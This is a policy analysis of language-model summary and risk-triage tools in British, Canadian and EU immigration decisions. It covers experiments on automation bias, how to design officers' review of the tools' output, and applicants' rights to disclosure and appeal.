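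Officials show selective adherence when they follow advice that fits a stereotype and question advice that doesn't. An officer might accept a high-risk label on a young man from a poor country but look for reasons to overrule the same label on a retired couple from a rich one. A department that monitors only the overall override rate won't notice this pattern. Overruling 20% of flags would look like healthy independence even if all the overruled flags belonged to applicants of two or three nationalities.

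### What the experiments found

#### Officials and algorithmic advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

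In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who also followed the algorithm no more than the expert. It found no such effect of the teacher's ethnic background.

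These experiments are the best evidence against assuming that officials defer to computers, but they have two limits. First, they compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so participants could have trusted both too much. Second, the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly guided by an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That alertness may fade, and officials in other countries may never have had it.

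In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a mock system that recommended where to expect crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. A visa officer who behaved like this would correct a tool when it contradicted a hunch but accept its output when it confirmed one, so the officer's review would give the least protection to applicants the officer already suspected.

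#### Advice from language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the setting of a visa office. The participants were 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits, and each received 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

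Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own, 76% with the most accurate chatbots, and 57% even with the least accurate, which were right 53% to 73% of the time. But on questions where the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell 18 percentage points from an unaided baseline of 38%, a loss of nearly half the correct answers.

Wrong chatbot suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Only four questions fell into that group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is still troubling because a department would expect its staff to catch these errors. The caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better than the rest.

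Gosciak and colleagues also found that caseworkers can trust a chatbot too little. Those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they often ignored it. Telling officers to trust the tool less would therefore make some decisions worse.

#### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

In some experiments, people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had been right unaided and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

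In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants each answered 72 questions and then discussed them with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. They moved towards the model's answer less often when it was wrong, so they had some ability to recognise its errors.

Having people decide before they see an AI's advice can still be better than showing them everything at once. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of forcing 199 people to think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a department that chooses a screen layout by officers' preferences could easily choose a less effective one.

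#### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources.

The physicians reacted to citations in the opposite way. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a citation but only 35% of the time when it had one. They also adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. The study used different answers for the two conditions, so those with citations may have been more persuasive for other reasons.

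The findings may differ because citations help readers who open them but also reassure readers who never check the source. If so, linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript would let officers check it but could lead them to check less. A department that adds these links should log how often officers open them.

None of these experiments tested immigration officers. The closest participants were the Dutch civil servants, the Los Angeles caseworkers, and judges in a Pakistani trial. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* calls for more behavioural research on how civil servants use AI, and lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks. Immigration departments are well placed to do some of this research because they have the officers, the tools and the completed case files.

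### Asking officers whether they were influenced

The Home Office explored over-reliance in its pilot of the asylum summary tool by interviewing 11 of the officers who had used it. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, or could have, because the tool doesn't replace any stage of the process. In its conclusions, the department again reported that users felt the tool did not influence decision-making.

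That accurately describes what the officers felt, but automation bias works largely without people noticing, and the Los Angeles caseworkers show how badly staff can misjudge a tool they have just used. The officers' argument about stages doesn't help either, because a summary can leave every stage in place and still change what the officer knows at the last one.

The number of interviews is also small. If one officer in ten had been influenced, knew it, and would admit it to the employer, a random sample of 11 would still have a 31% chance (0.9<sup>11</sup>) of including no such officer. Even a true rate of almost one in four would be compatible with the result at the usual 5% threshold.

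A department that relies on its staff's opinions of a tool can miss that the tool has no clear benefit. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado of a language model that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight rated it useful and said they would use it. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved the tool saw no clear difference.

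The Colorado reviewers also preferred drafts that people wrote without the tool during the trial to the questions adjudicators had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. People may have been more careful because they were taking part in a trial and had no backlog to clear. The same could be true of officers in the British pilot, who knew that the department was watching a new tool. Their habits could be quite different after a year of ordinary work.

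The Home Office had a comparison group, and the outcomes for the most common nationality didn't differ significantly. But specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so this is weak evidence about over-reliance.

### Where the 23 minutes came from

The pilot's time savings offer indirect evidence about how officers used the summaries. Officers spent about 49 minutes reviewing a transcript with the tool, compared with 72 without it, so either they read less of the transcript or they got through the same material faster. Officers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, as Norris told Parliament in April 2026.

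At 300 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 50-page transcript takes about 63 minutes to read, so an officer couldn't finish it in 49 minutes, let alone read the summary as well. A 30-page transcript takes about 38 minutes, which would leave 11 for the summary and some checking. The Home Office didn't report the average transcript length, so this rough calculation can't settle the question.

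The department can reasonably answer that it designed the tool for "(re)familiarisation", and interviewed officers described the summary as a refresher. An officer might interview a claimant in March and write the decision in May. The summary helps an officer who has already read the transcript remember the case without rereading much of it.

There is also good evidence that a language model can speed up a review without making it worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt claims that nobody had contested. The students decided whether each claim met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Some had an AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted the documents it relied on. These students worked 25.9% faster than the others and were 6% more accurate.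 They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

That assistant saved the most time on requirements that made students search many pages for a particular fact. It took them straight to the passage. The British tool couldn't do this in the pilot, because its summaries had no references. A payment date is also easier to confirm from one passage than a claimant's credibility, which can depend on how answers 30 pages apart fit together.

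Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone did not improve speed or quality, perhaps because students still read the whole document when they had to answer for all of it.

Some of the 23 minutes saved therefore probably came from officers reading less, though how much is unknown. The Home Office could find out by comparing officers who conducted the interview with those who inherited the case. If the summary works as a refresher, most of the saving should be among officers who conducted the interview, since the others have no interview to remember. A large saving among officers who had never met the claimant would suggest that they were reading the summary instead of the transcript.

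Even using the summary as a refresher carries some risk, because an officer who remembers the interview only vaguely may fill the gaps from the summary and then feel sure that the claimant said those things.

### The arithmetic of caught errors

Suppose that 10% of summaries contain a serious error, so that 1,000 cases include 100 faulty summaries. If officers catch 60% of these errors, 40 faulty summaries remain when they make their decisions, compared with 70 if they catch 30%.

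| Faulty summaries per 1,000 | Share that officers catch | Faulty summaries left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 220 | 60% | 88 |

The third row shows why a better model doesn't automatically mean fewer mistakes in decisions. Halving the error rate leaves the same number of mistakes if officers become so trusting that they catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. The last row uses the 22% failure rate from the Home Office's checks of live summaries. Officers would have to catch 82% of those failures to leave only 40 uncaught.

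Catch rates between 30% and 60% are consistent with the experiments. The physicians kept their correct answers despite wrong advice 65% of the time overall, and 35% of the time when the advice had a citation. Both figures cover only cases where the physician already knew the answer. An officer who relies on a summary for the facts often doesn't know the answer, so the catch rate in practice could be lower.

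If one in five of the remaining faulty summaries changes the decision, 40 of them lead to eight wrong decisions and 70 lead to 14. These could include grants as well as refusals. In asylum cases, only a claimant who was wrongly refused has a reason to report the mistake.

A second review helps less when the manager reads the same summary as the officer, because the manager is likely to miss the same errors. If the officer catches 60 of 100 errors and the manager independently catches 60% of the rest, 16 remain. If the manager catches only 20% of the rest because both relied on the summary, 32 remain. A manager who starts from the transcript takes longer but is much more likely to catch errors the officer missed.

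### Designing the review

#### Deciding before seeing the output

An officer who records the main facts and a provisional view before seeing a tool's output is less likely to anchor on it. The record then shows any change of mind, so the department can calculate how often officers switch to the tool's answer and how often the switch is right.

Locking the summary until the officer has read the whole transcript doesn't prevent every mistake, as the physicians' results show. If the British tool saves time mainly by refreshing officers' memories, the lock should preserve most of the savings. The department could try this for a month. If most of the 23 minutes disappeared, that would show the savings had come from reading less.

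#### Hiding risk flags

In Canada's two-step process, IRCC withholds the fraud-pattern tool's output from the officers who decide applications. This should counter automation bias, anchoring and selective adherence.

However, an officer who sees that somebody called the applicant's bank may guess that the file was flagged. The department can make that guess less reliable by sending some randomly chosen files for the same checks. IRCC's briefing reports no test of whether its arrangement changes decisions.

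#### Planting errors

Airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens by adding fake images of weapons to the scans of real bags. An immigration department can similarly put known errors into a small share of summaries and count how many the officers report. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from a rate of 30%.

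The planted errors should include missing facts as well as false statements, and the department should report the results for each type separately. Officers may catch most invented arrest warrants but hardly any missing police reports, and a combined rate would hide the difference. The software must also correct the planted errors in a summary before the officer can issue a decision. A department that can't guarantee this should plant errors only in copies of finished cases, although officers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

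The practice may help to maintain officers' attention as well as measure it. An officer who finds an error every few weeks has a reason to keep opening the transcript.

#### Limiting the workload

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises reviews which found that people are especially likely to skip checking when they have a lot to think about. Checks can also fail under pressure without AI, as they did at the Los Angeles court whose debt cases the law students reviewed. Its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case, although the files run to about 55 pages and trained research assistants needed 14 minutes for the same checks. In a random sample of about 90 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have stopped them.

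In 2021, inspectors found that pressure to meet targets was affecting morale among British asylum staff and causing people to leave, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*.

A time-saving tool can increase that pressure if managers raise targets in response. An officer who did nothing but review transcripts for 7.4 hours could finish six a day at 72 minutes each, or nine at 49. A target of nine leaves no time for checks beyond those officers did in the pilot. If proper checks take another ten minutes, the target should be seven. The department should measure how long a careful review takes with the tool before it sets a target.

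Timestamps can help show when reviews are too fast. In Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications*, Canadian immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo describes refusal reasons with exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which he says raises doubts about whether anyone had reviewed the substance. There could be an innocent explanation, such as the officer writing the reasons elsewhere and saving everything at once. A log of when the officer opened each document would settle the question.

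#### Making it as easy to reject as to accept

Croydon's approval rules made it easier for visa officers to agree with the streaming tool than to disagree.

A newer British example is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. IPIC applies rules to the department's records and recommends which case or action staff should consider next. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. The department has no targets for acceptances or rejections, according to a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information rights regulator. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC isn't an automated decision-making tool and involves no profiling.

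The absence of targets is a safeguard, but rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the training manuals, staff who reject a recommendation have to tick boxes and write an explanation, while staff who accept one click a button and confirm that they have updated the case elsewhere. The campaign group Privacy International attached redacted IPIC manuals to *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), its complaint to the regulator.

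The Home Office may have a good reason to ask staff why they reject a recommendation, since the answers can help it correct bad rules. But it also needs to ask why they accept one, or it can't tell whether they considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically. It could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases, or for a fuller explanation in a random sample of each. Outsiders can't easily check the quality of the recommendations. In November 2024, the ICO ruled that the department could withhold parts of the rules because publishing them would harm immigration control.

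#### Training officers on the tool

Training can improve judgment if it covers the tool that staff use. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts into three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. Training also reduced inappropriate delegation to it, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

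Greater use came with less misuse, which is encouraging. But The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before, so they had more to learn than officers who already use one every day.

### Can human review justify a bad tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 of them and found that they mostly require people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies nevertheless make a flawed tool look safe. They also let a department blame the officer when something goes wrong, even though the department chose the tool and set the officer's targets.

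Some of the British and Canadian evidence fits this argument. The British minister pointed to the human in the loop when asked about bad summaries, and IRCC said in Kémy Adé's refusal letter that an officer had verified the content, but neither showed that the checking worked.

Even officers who catch only 30% of faulty summaries are arguably better than no reviewers. The physicians made better decisions overall with the language model, even though its output sometimes led them to abandon a right answer. Officers without a tool also make mistakes, and *Man and machine* describes extreme differences between asylum judges who received their cases at random. If officers working alone would misread 50 files in 1,000, a tool that leaves 40 faulty summaries after review could be an improvement, but one that leaves 70 probably isn't.

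This reply is a good argument for keeping the officer, which Green doesn't oppose. It doesn't show that a particular tool is good enough, because that depends on what share of the tool's errors officers catch, and neither the Home Office nor IRCC has published that figure. Green proposes that before an agency deploys an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. For a summary tool, that evidence would come from a trial in which officers work at their normal pace, some with summaries containing planted errors and others from the transcript alone. If the officers with the tool make serious mistakes more often than those without it, the department should withdraw it, however many people sign off each decision.

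## Telling applicants and letting them challenge the decision

Applicants can catch some mistakes by a tool that officers miss, because officers know an applicant's life only from the file. If a tool's summary says that police "confronted" an asylum claimant at home on 3 May, and she was somewhere else that day, she can spot the error without searching a 50-page transcript. But she can help only if the department tells her about the summary, shows it to her and lets her correct it before the decision. If the department still refuses her, she needs its real reasons, enough time to challenge them, and a reviewer who can change the decision.

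### Telling applicants about the tool

The Home Office doesn't tell asylum claimants that a language model has summarised their interview. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI hadn't changed this. Anna Turley, who took over as minister in July, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told", according to Illingworth. In an earlier freedom of information response, quoted in Open Rights Group's legal opinion, the department said it doesn't tell them because the tool is an additional aid and officers still have to review the full transcript.

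A claimant who looked for general information would find little. The 2023 version of the Home Office's privacy notice, *Borders, immigration and citizenship*, mentioned "degrees of automation" but not language models, and the notice has since been revised. Neither asylum tool is on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered tools that summarise text. The Home Office told campaigners that it began developing its tools before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

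Freedom of information requests haven't filled the gap. According to Illingworth, the department refused five of ten requests about the tools because answering would cost too much. In June 2026, the information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the department could also withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots. The issue will soon matter more because, according to Norris, the department is developing a letter-writing assistant for asylum caseworkers.

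Canada has gone further in at least one case, by including a disclaimer about generated content in Kémy Adé's refusal letter. The letter listed false job duties, and the disclaimer offered a likely explanation for them. But she could spot them only because they were in the letter. A disclaimer wouldn't have revealed the same errors in a summary that only the officer read. The disclaimer also came with the refusal, too late to prevent the mistake.

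A useful notice has to come before the decision and describe what the tool does. If a department writes, "We will use a language model to summarise your interview, and we will send you the summary to correct", the applicant knows what to expect and what she can do. A notice such as "We may use AI to improve our services" is true of almost any department and gives her nothing to act on.

### Seeing the summary and correcting it

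Illingworth points out that claimants in Britain can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary. The corrected transcript protects a claimant on appeal, because the judge will read it, but it protects her less at the first decision if the officer relies on the summary.

In *R (Dirshe) v Home Secretary* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held that asylum claimants could tape-record their interviews if they had no lawyer or interpreter of their own present. Without a recording, a claimant had no good way to prove that the official record was wrong. A claimant who isn't shown the summary of her interview has a similar problem. She can't check it for errors, even if, as the Home Office could point out, she now has the transcript.

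In the United States, if USCIS intends to deny an application because of damaging information that the applicant doesn't know about, its regulations generally require it to disclose the information and let her rebut it. Canadian courts similarly expect officers to disclose outside information, such as a tip from a neighbour, before relying on it. A department could fairly argue that an accurate summary of the applicant's own documents isn't outside information, but a fact invented in the summary didn't come from her or her documents.

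The Home Office has published no test of how many errors claimants would find in a summary. Many claimants don't read English well, some have no lawyer, and some would find it painful to read another account of their abuse. The department therefore shouldn't treat silence as agreement, or later use a claimant's failure to correct a summary as evidence that she is lying. Officers should still make their own checks, even when claimants send corrections.

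### The March 2026 legal opinion

In their legal opinion, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argue for disclosure on two separate grounds, fairness and data protection.

On fairness, they argue that asylum claimants have a common law right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to see the summaries, because a wrong refusal is so serious. They consider the argument strongest for the interview summary, since a claimant is well placed to correct an account of what she said. They conclude that not informing claimants is likely to be unlawful.

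The government's best reply is that officers who use a summary also properly consider all the original material. The barristers see no problem with the rationality of a decision made that way. Ministers say officers do this, and Norris told Parliament that quality checks cover whether officers considered every document submitted. But according to Illingworth, those checks don't cover the summary itself, and an officer can list a transcript as considered without having read all of it. The 23 minutes saved per case also suggest that some officers read less.

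Even if officers do rely on the summaries, a court might not order disclosure. Officials often write notes for one another, and English law doesn't generally require them to show each note to the person concerned before a decision. The case for disclosure is strongest when the officer believes a damaging statement in the summary that the claimant has had no chance to answer, and weaker when the summary only repeats her account accurately.

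The data protection argument applies whether or not the officer relied on the summary. A summary of an asylum interview is personal data, often about religion, politics or sexuality. British law requires the department to process such data transparently and accurately, and generally gives people rights to see it and correct mistakes. The barristers conclude that the department breaches the law if it produces an inaccurate summary, doesn't tell claimants about the tool, or denies them the chance to see and correct the output.

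They may go too far on accuracy, because the law requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Home Office could point to its checks and its feedback inbox. But it would be harder to argue that it had taken every reasonable step if it hadn't asked the applicant, who knows the facts.

#### The immigration exemption

British law lets the Home Office restrict some data rights when using them would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers couldn't foresee how this exemption would apply to the summaries. The regulator's guide, ICO's *Immigration exemption*, supports them because the Home Office must apply the exemption case by case, show a real and substantial risk, and weigh that risk against the person's interests. The exemption can restrict the rights to be informed and to see data, but not the right to have mistakes corrected.

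In a closely matching example from the ICO, a refused asylum claimant asks for all her personal information so that she can appeal. The department isn't investigating her and has no confidential intelligence about her, so it has to disclose what it holds. A lawyer in such a case should therefore ask specifically for any AI-generated summary. The Home Office must have kept some of these summaries, since its specialists have checked a sample.

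The applicant can use data protection law to get a false statement corrected, but the correction doesn't overturn the refusal. It still matters, because an uncorrected summary could mislead the officer who decides her next application. According to the 2023 privacy notice, the Home Office typically keeps data for 15 years after the last action on a case.

### Information rights in the EU

EU law gives applicants several rights to information about a tool, but each has a gap.

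| Right | When it applies | What the applicant gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk tool makes or assists a decision about her | Notice that the authority is using it | Contains no explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The authority decides on the basis of a high-risk tool's output | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Doesn't cover exempted tools |
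| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is solely automated | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Rarely covers text that an officer reads |
| GDPR, Article 15(3) | The authority processes data about her | A copy of that data | May not include analysis of her case |

Article 86 of the AI Act looks like the best fit because it requires "clear and meaningful explanations", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused asylum claimant should meet this condition easily, while a refused tourist would find it harder, though someone kept from visiting her children could invoke the right to family life.

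The most serious limit is that Article 86 applies only to tools classed as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators may argue that the exceptions cover their tools, and then wouldn't have to explain the system to the people it affects. Summary tools are likely to raise this problem because a provider can claim the exception for preparatory tasks if the tool's summaries are neutral. An applicant who suspects that the summary of her case was slanted then has no right under Article 86 to the explanation that might help her prove it.

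Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it depends on the classification rules that the omnibus postponed, so applicants probably can't use it before December 2027, or August 2030 for some older tools.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR already applies. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), the Austrian credit-check case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, so a general brochure about how the scoring works wouldn't be enough.

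Under the same ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings*. An immigration department therefore couldn't refuse every request by citing its supplier's confidentiality clause.

But this right covers only solely automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the *SCHUFA* ruling interpreted that category broadly, yet a two-page summary probably still wouldn't qualify. The most detailed right to an explanation is therefore least useful against tools that write such summaries, which language models have made common.

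The ordinary right to a copy of one's data is more promising for summaries. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12 and C-372/12), decided in 2014, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their case. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data, but the legal analysis wasn't. By that standard, an applicant could obtain the part of a summary that records her saying the police confronted her, but perhaps not a passage on whether her account met the legal test. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017, the Court treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as the candidate's personal data, so an applicant could argue that a comment on her credibility is also her personal data.

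### Deadlines

A refused asylum claimant in Britain normally has 14 days to appeal, but the Home Office has a month, and sometimes longer, to answer a request for her data. She has to appeal before she knows what the summary contained and add any argument about it later. In Canada, an applicant has 15 days to apply to the Federal Court if an officer made the decision inside the country, and 60 if an officer made it abroad. A request for government records can easily take 30 days or more, which is too long for applicants with the 15-day deadline and takes at least half the time of those with 60 days.

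Applicants abroad need extra time to challenge a refusal because they have to find a lawyer in another country, pay across borders and gather documents, sometimes with a poor internet connection. The officer's note that IRCC now sends with most refusals can save them a separate request, but it doesn't include everything the officer read. A department should send the refusal, the reasons and any generated summary together in electronic form, and count the deadline from the day the applicant receives them.

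Even a generous deadline won't help the engineer, because she would probably still be waiting for a court when her sister got married. A chance to correct the summary before the decision would help her more than any right to challenge the decision later.

### Routes of challenge

#### Reconsideration and administrative review

An applicant can ask the department to look at its decision again. This is quick and cheap, and it got Adé's file reopened. But an officer in Canada doesn't have to reopen a file, and asking doesn't normally extend the deadline for going to court. Germany offered a more formal version to people refused visas at its consulates until July 2025, when it abolished the procedure. They now have to go to the administrative court to challenge a refusal.

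Britain offers administrative review, in which a different official checks the decision for casework errors, for many work and study applications but not for visitor visas. Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student, asked for a review after the Home Office refused to let her stay on after her studies. According to the Upper Tribunal, the result came more than six months after the refusal, and she was refused again.

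Both routes can correct errors in an undisclosed summary if the reviewer opens the original file. The department should therefore not show the reviewer any generated text until they have reached a view.

#### Appeals in Europe and Britain

The EU's Visa Code leaves the details of Schengen visa appeals to national law, but in *El Hassani* (C-403/16, December 2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that member states must guarantee a judicial appeal at some stage. Poland's consul in Rabat had refused a visa to a Moroccan man whose wife and child were Polish, and had rejected his request to reconsider. Polish law didn't let him challenge the refusal in court.

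*El Hassani* entitles applicants to challenge a refusal before a judge, but it doesn't specify how closely the judge should examine the file or whether to demand a tool's output. National procedure decides much of that, within limits. An applicant could cite *El Hassani* together with the Court's ruling in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* to argue that an appeal isn't effective if the consulate withholds the text that led to the refusal.

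An appeal on the merits is the strongest remedy. The judge in a British asylum appeal hears the claimant's own evidence, and so can notice that the claimant reported threats to the police even if the language model's summary omitted it. But the claimant may win without anyone discovering the omission, in which case the department does not find out that its tool made a mistake.

The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, would change this route by creating an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*. The authority would decide appeals about refugee status and family life, among other things. Cosmopolis' *The proposed 'Independent Immigration Appeals Authority'* argues that legally qualified people should continue to decide these appeals. Claimants could still appeal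 to the Upper Tribunal, but they could no longer seek judicial review of the authority's decisions, according to an MP's note in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)*. EIN reports that Amnesty UK warns the Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny.

Whoever hears the appeals, the procedure rules could solve much of the disclosure problem by requiring the Home Office to file any model-generated summary along with the interview transcript. Without such a rule, the department can say that it relied only on the transcript and leave the summary out.

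#### Judicial review in Canada

A Canadian judge compares the officer's reasons with the record. If the officer calls the engineer's deposit unexplained but the file contains the contract for the sale of her flat, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing that a summary existed.

A court reviewing the decision is much less likely to detect a slanted summary if it mentions everything but puts the deposit under the heading "financial concerns". The officer's reasons may be defensible on the documents, even though a different layout might have led to a visa. The applicant would need the summary to show this, and the Federal Court's ruling in Mehrara's case shows that the department may already have deleted such material.

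If the applicant wins in court and another officer decides the case again, that officer should work from the original documents. Otherwise, the same tool with the same instructions could repeat the omission, and the applicant could receive the same decision after months in court.

#### The US bar on reviewing visa refusals

American courts generally do not review visa refusals, under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability. They make a narrow exception when a refusal burdens the constitutional rights of someone in the United States.

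The exception comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and argued that keeping him out violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, judges won't look behind it or weigh it against the professors' rights. The deciding justices in *Din* applied this test when they accepted a bare citation of the terrorism provisions, but they left open the possibility of looking further if the applicant's wife made an affirmative showing of bad faith.

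*Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) narrowed the exception further. A consular officer refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, because of suspected unlawful activity. Only during the litigation did the government explain that it believed he belonged to the gang MS-13. The couple denied it and suspected that the officer had misread his tattoos. The Supreme Court held that a citizen has no constitutional right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz couldn't use her marriage to get the refusal reviewed.

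These rulings leave applicants almost no way to challenge a language model's mistake. Suppose a model's summary wrongly described an applicant as a gang member. Because the officer believed the summary, they would be citing a genuine legal provision in good faith, and *Din* mainly allows challenges to decisions made in bad faith. The applicant's only real hope would be to persuade the consulate to look again, without knowing what the officer had read.

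#### What each route can find

The table assumes that the applicant never sees the summary.

| Route | False fact repeated in the reasons | Important fact left out | Slanted emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration or administrative review | Likely, if she points it out | Only if the reviewer reads the original file | Unlikely |
| Appeal on the merits | Likely | Likely, because the tribunal hears the evidence again | Can correct the result without finding the cause |
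| Judicial review in Canada | Likely, but it must have mattered | If the record contains strong evidence that the reasons ignore | Rarely |
| Court challenge to a US visa refusal | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

Disclosure would help most in the last column. In any system with a real reviewer, an applicant who can compare the summary with the transcript can challenge a heading or a missing qualification.

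### Objections to disclosure

#### Fraud

Departments worry that people will use disclosed information to evade checks. The ICO accepts this concern in one of its examples, in which the Home Office refuses to tell a traveller why an electronic passport gate rejected them, because the answer would reveal how the gates work. A triage tool's fraud patterns deserve similar protection. If an applicant learned that deposits above a certain size triggered a phone call to the bank, she could tell others to keep their deposits below that size.

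An applicant can't use a summary of her own interview to evade a check, because she already knows what she said. The case for disclosing the tool's instructions is less clear, because they might show which details officers look for. The Home Office withholds them on security grounds, which the barristers find hard to understand. It could show them to an independent expert or a judge without publishing them.

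When an application is flagged as a risk, the department can tell the applicant the concern without revealing the rule that triggered the flag. For example, an officer can write, "We could not confirm that your employer exists", and ask for proof.

Claimants might use corrections to improve their stories, though their comments on the summary don't change the transcript. The officer can limit corrections at this stage to whether the summary matches the interview, and deal with new facts through the usual process for further evidence.

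#### Delay

Disclosure does take time. If a department sent summaries to 1,000 people it proposed to refuse and spent an average of 15 minutes on each reply, the work would take 250 hours and cost £10,000 at £40 an hour. It would also use up 15 of the 23 minutes per case that the British tool saved in the pilot. But an asylum appeal costs about £4,000, according to a Times report cited in the legal opinion, so the work would pay for itself if it prevented three appeals.

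That leaves out the benefit to people the department would otherwise have wrongly refused, and the cost of translation, which could exceed the cost of the officers' time for claimants without a lawyer. The department could reduce the delay by generating the summary straight after the interview and sending it with the transcript, which the claimant can already correct. A separate round of comments would be disproportionate for visitor visas, which officers often decide in minutes. For those, the department could send the summary with the refusal and offer quick reconsideration.

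### What tribunals demand of applicants' lawyers

Tribunals already expect more openness from applicants' lawyers than most departments offer applicants. The Upper Tribunal's ruling in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* dealt with two sets of false citations. In one case, an adviser had cited an asylum judgment that never existed, and his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI search by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about that judgment, it named a different set of judges each time they reworded the question. In the other case, Munir's, the grounds cited four authorities that the judge couldn't find as described, including a distorted version of the judge's own decision.

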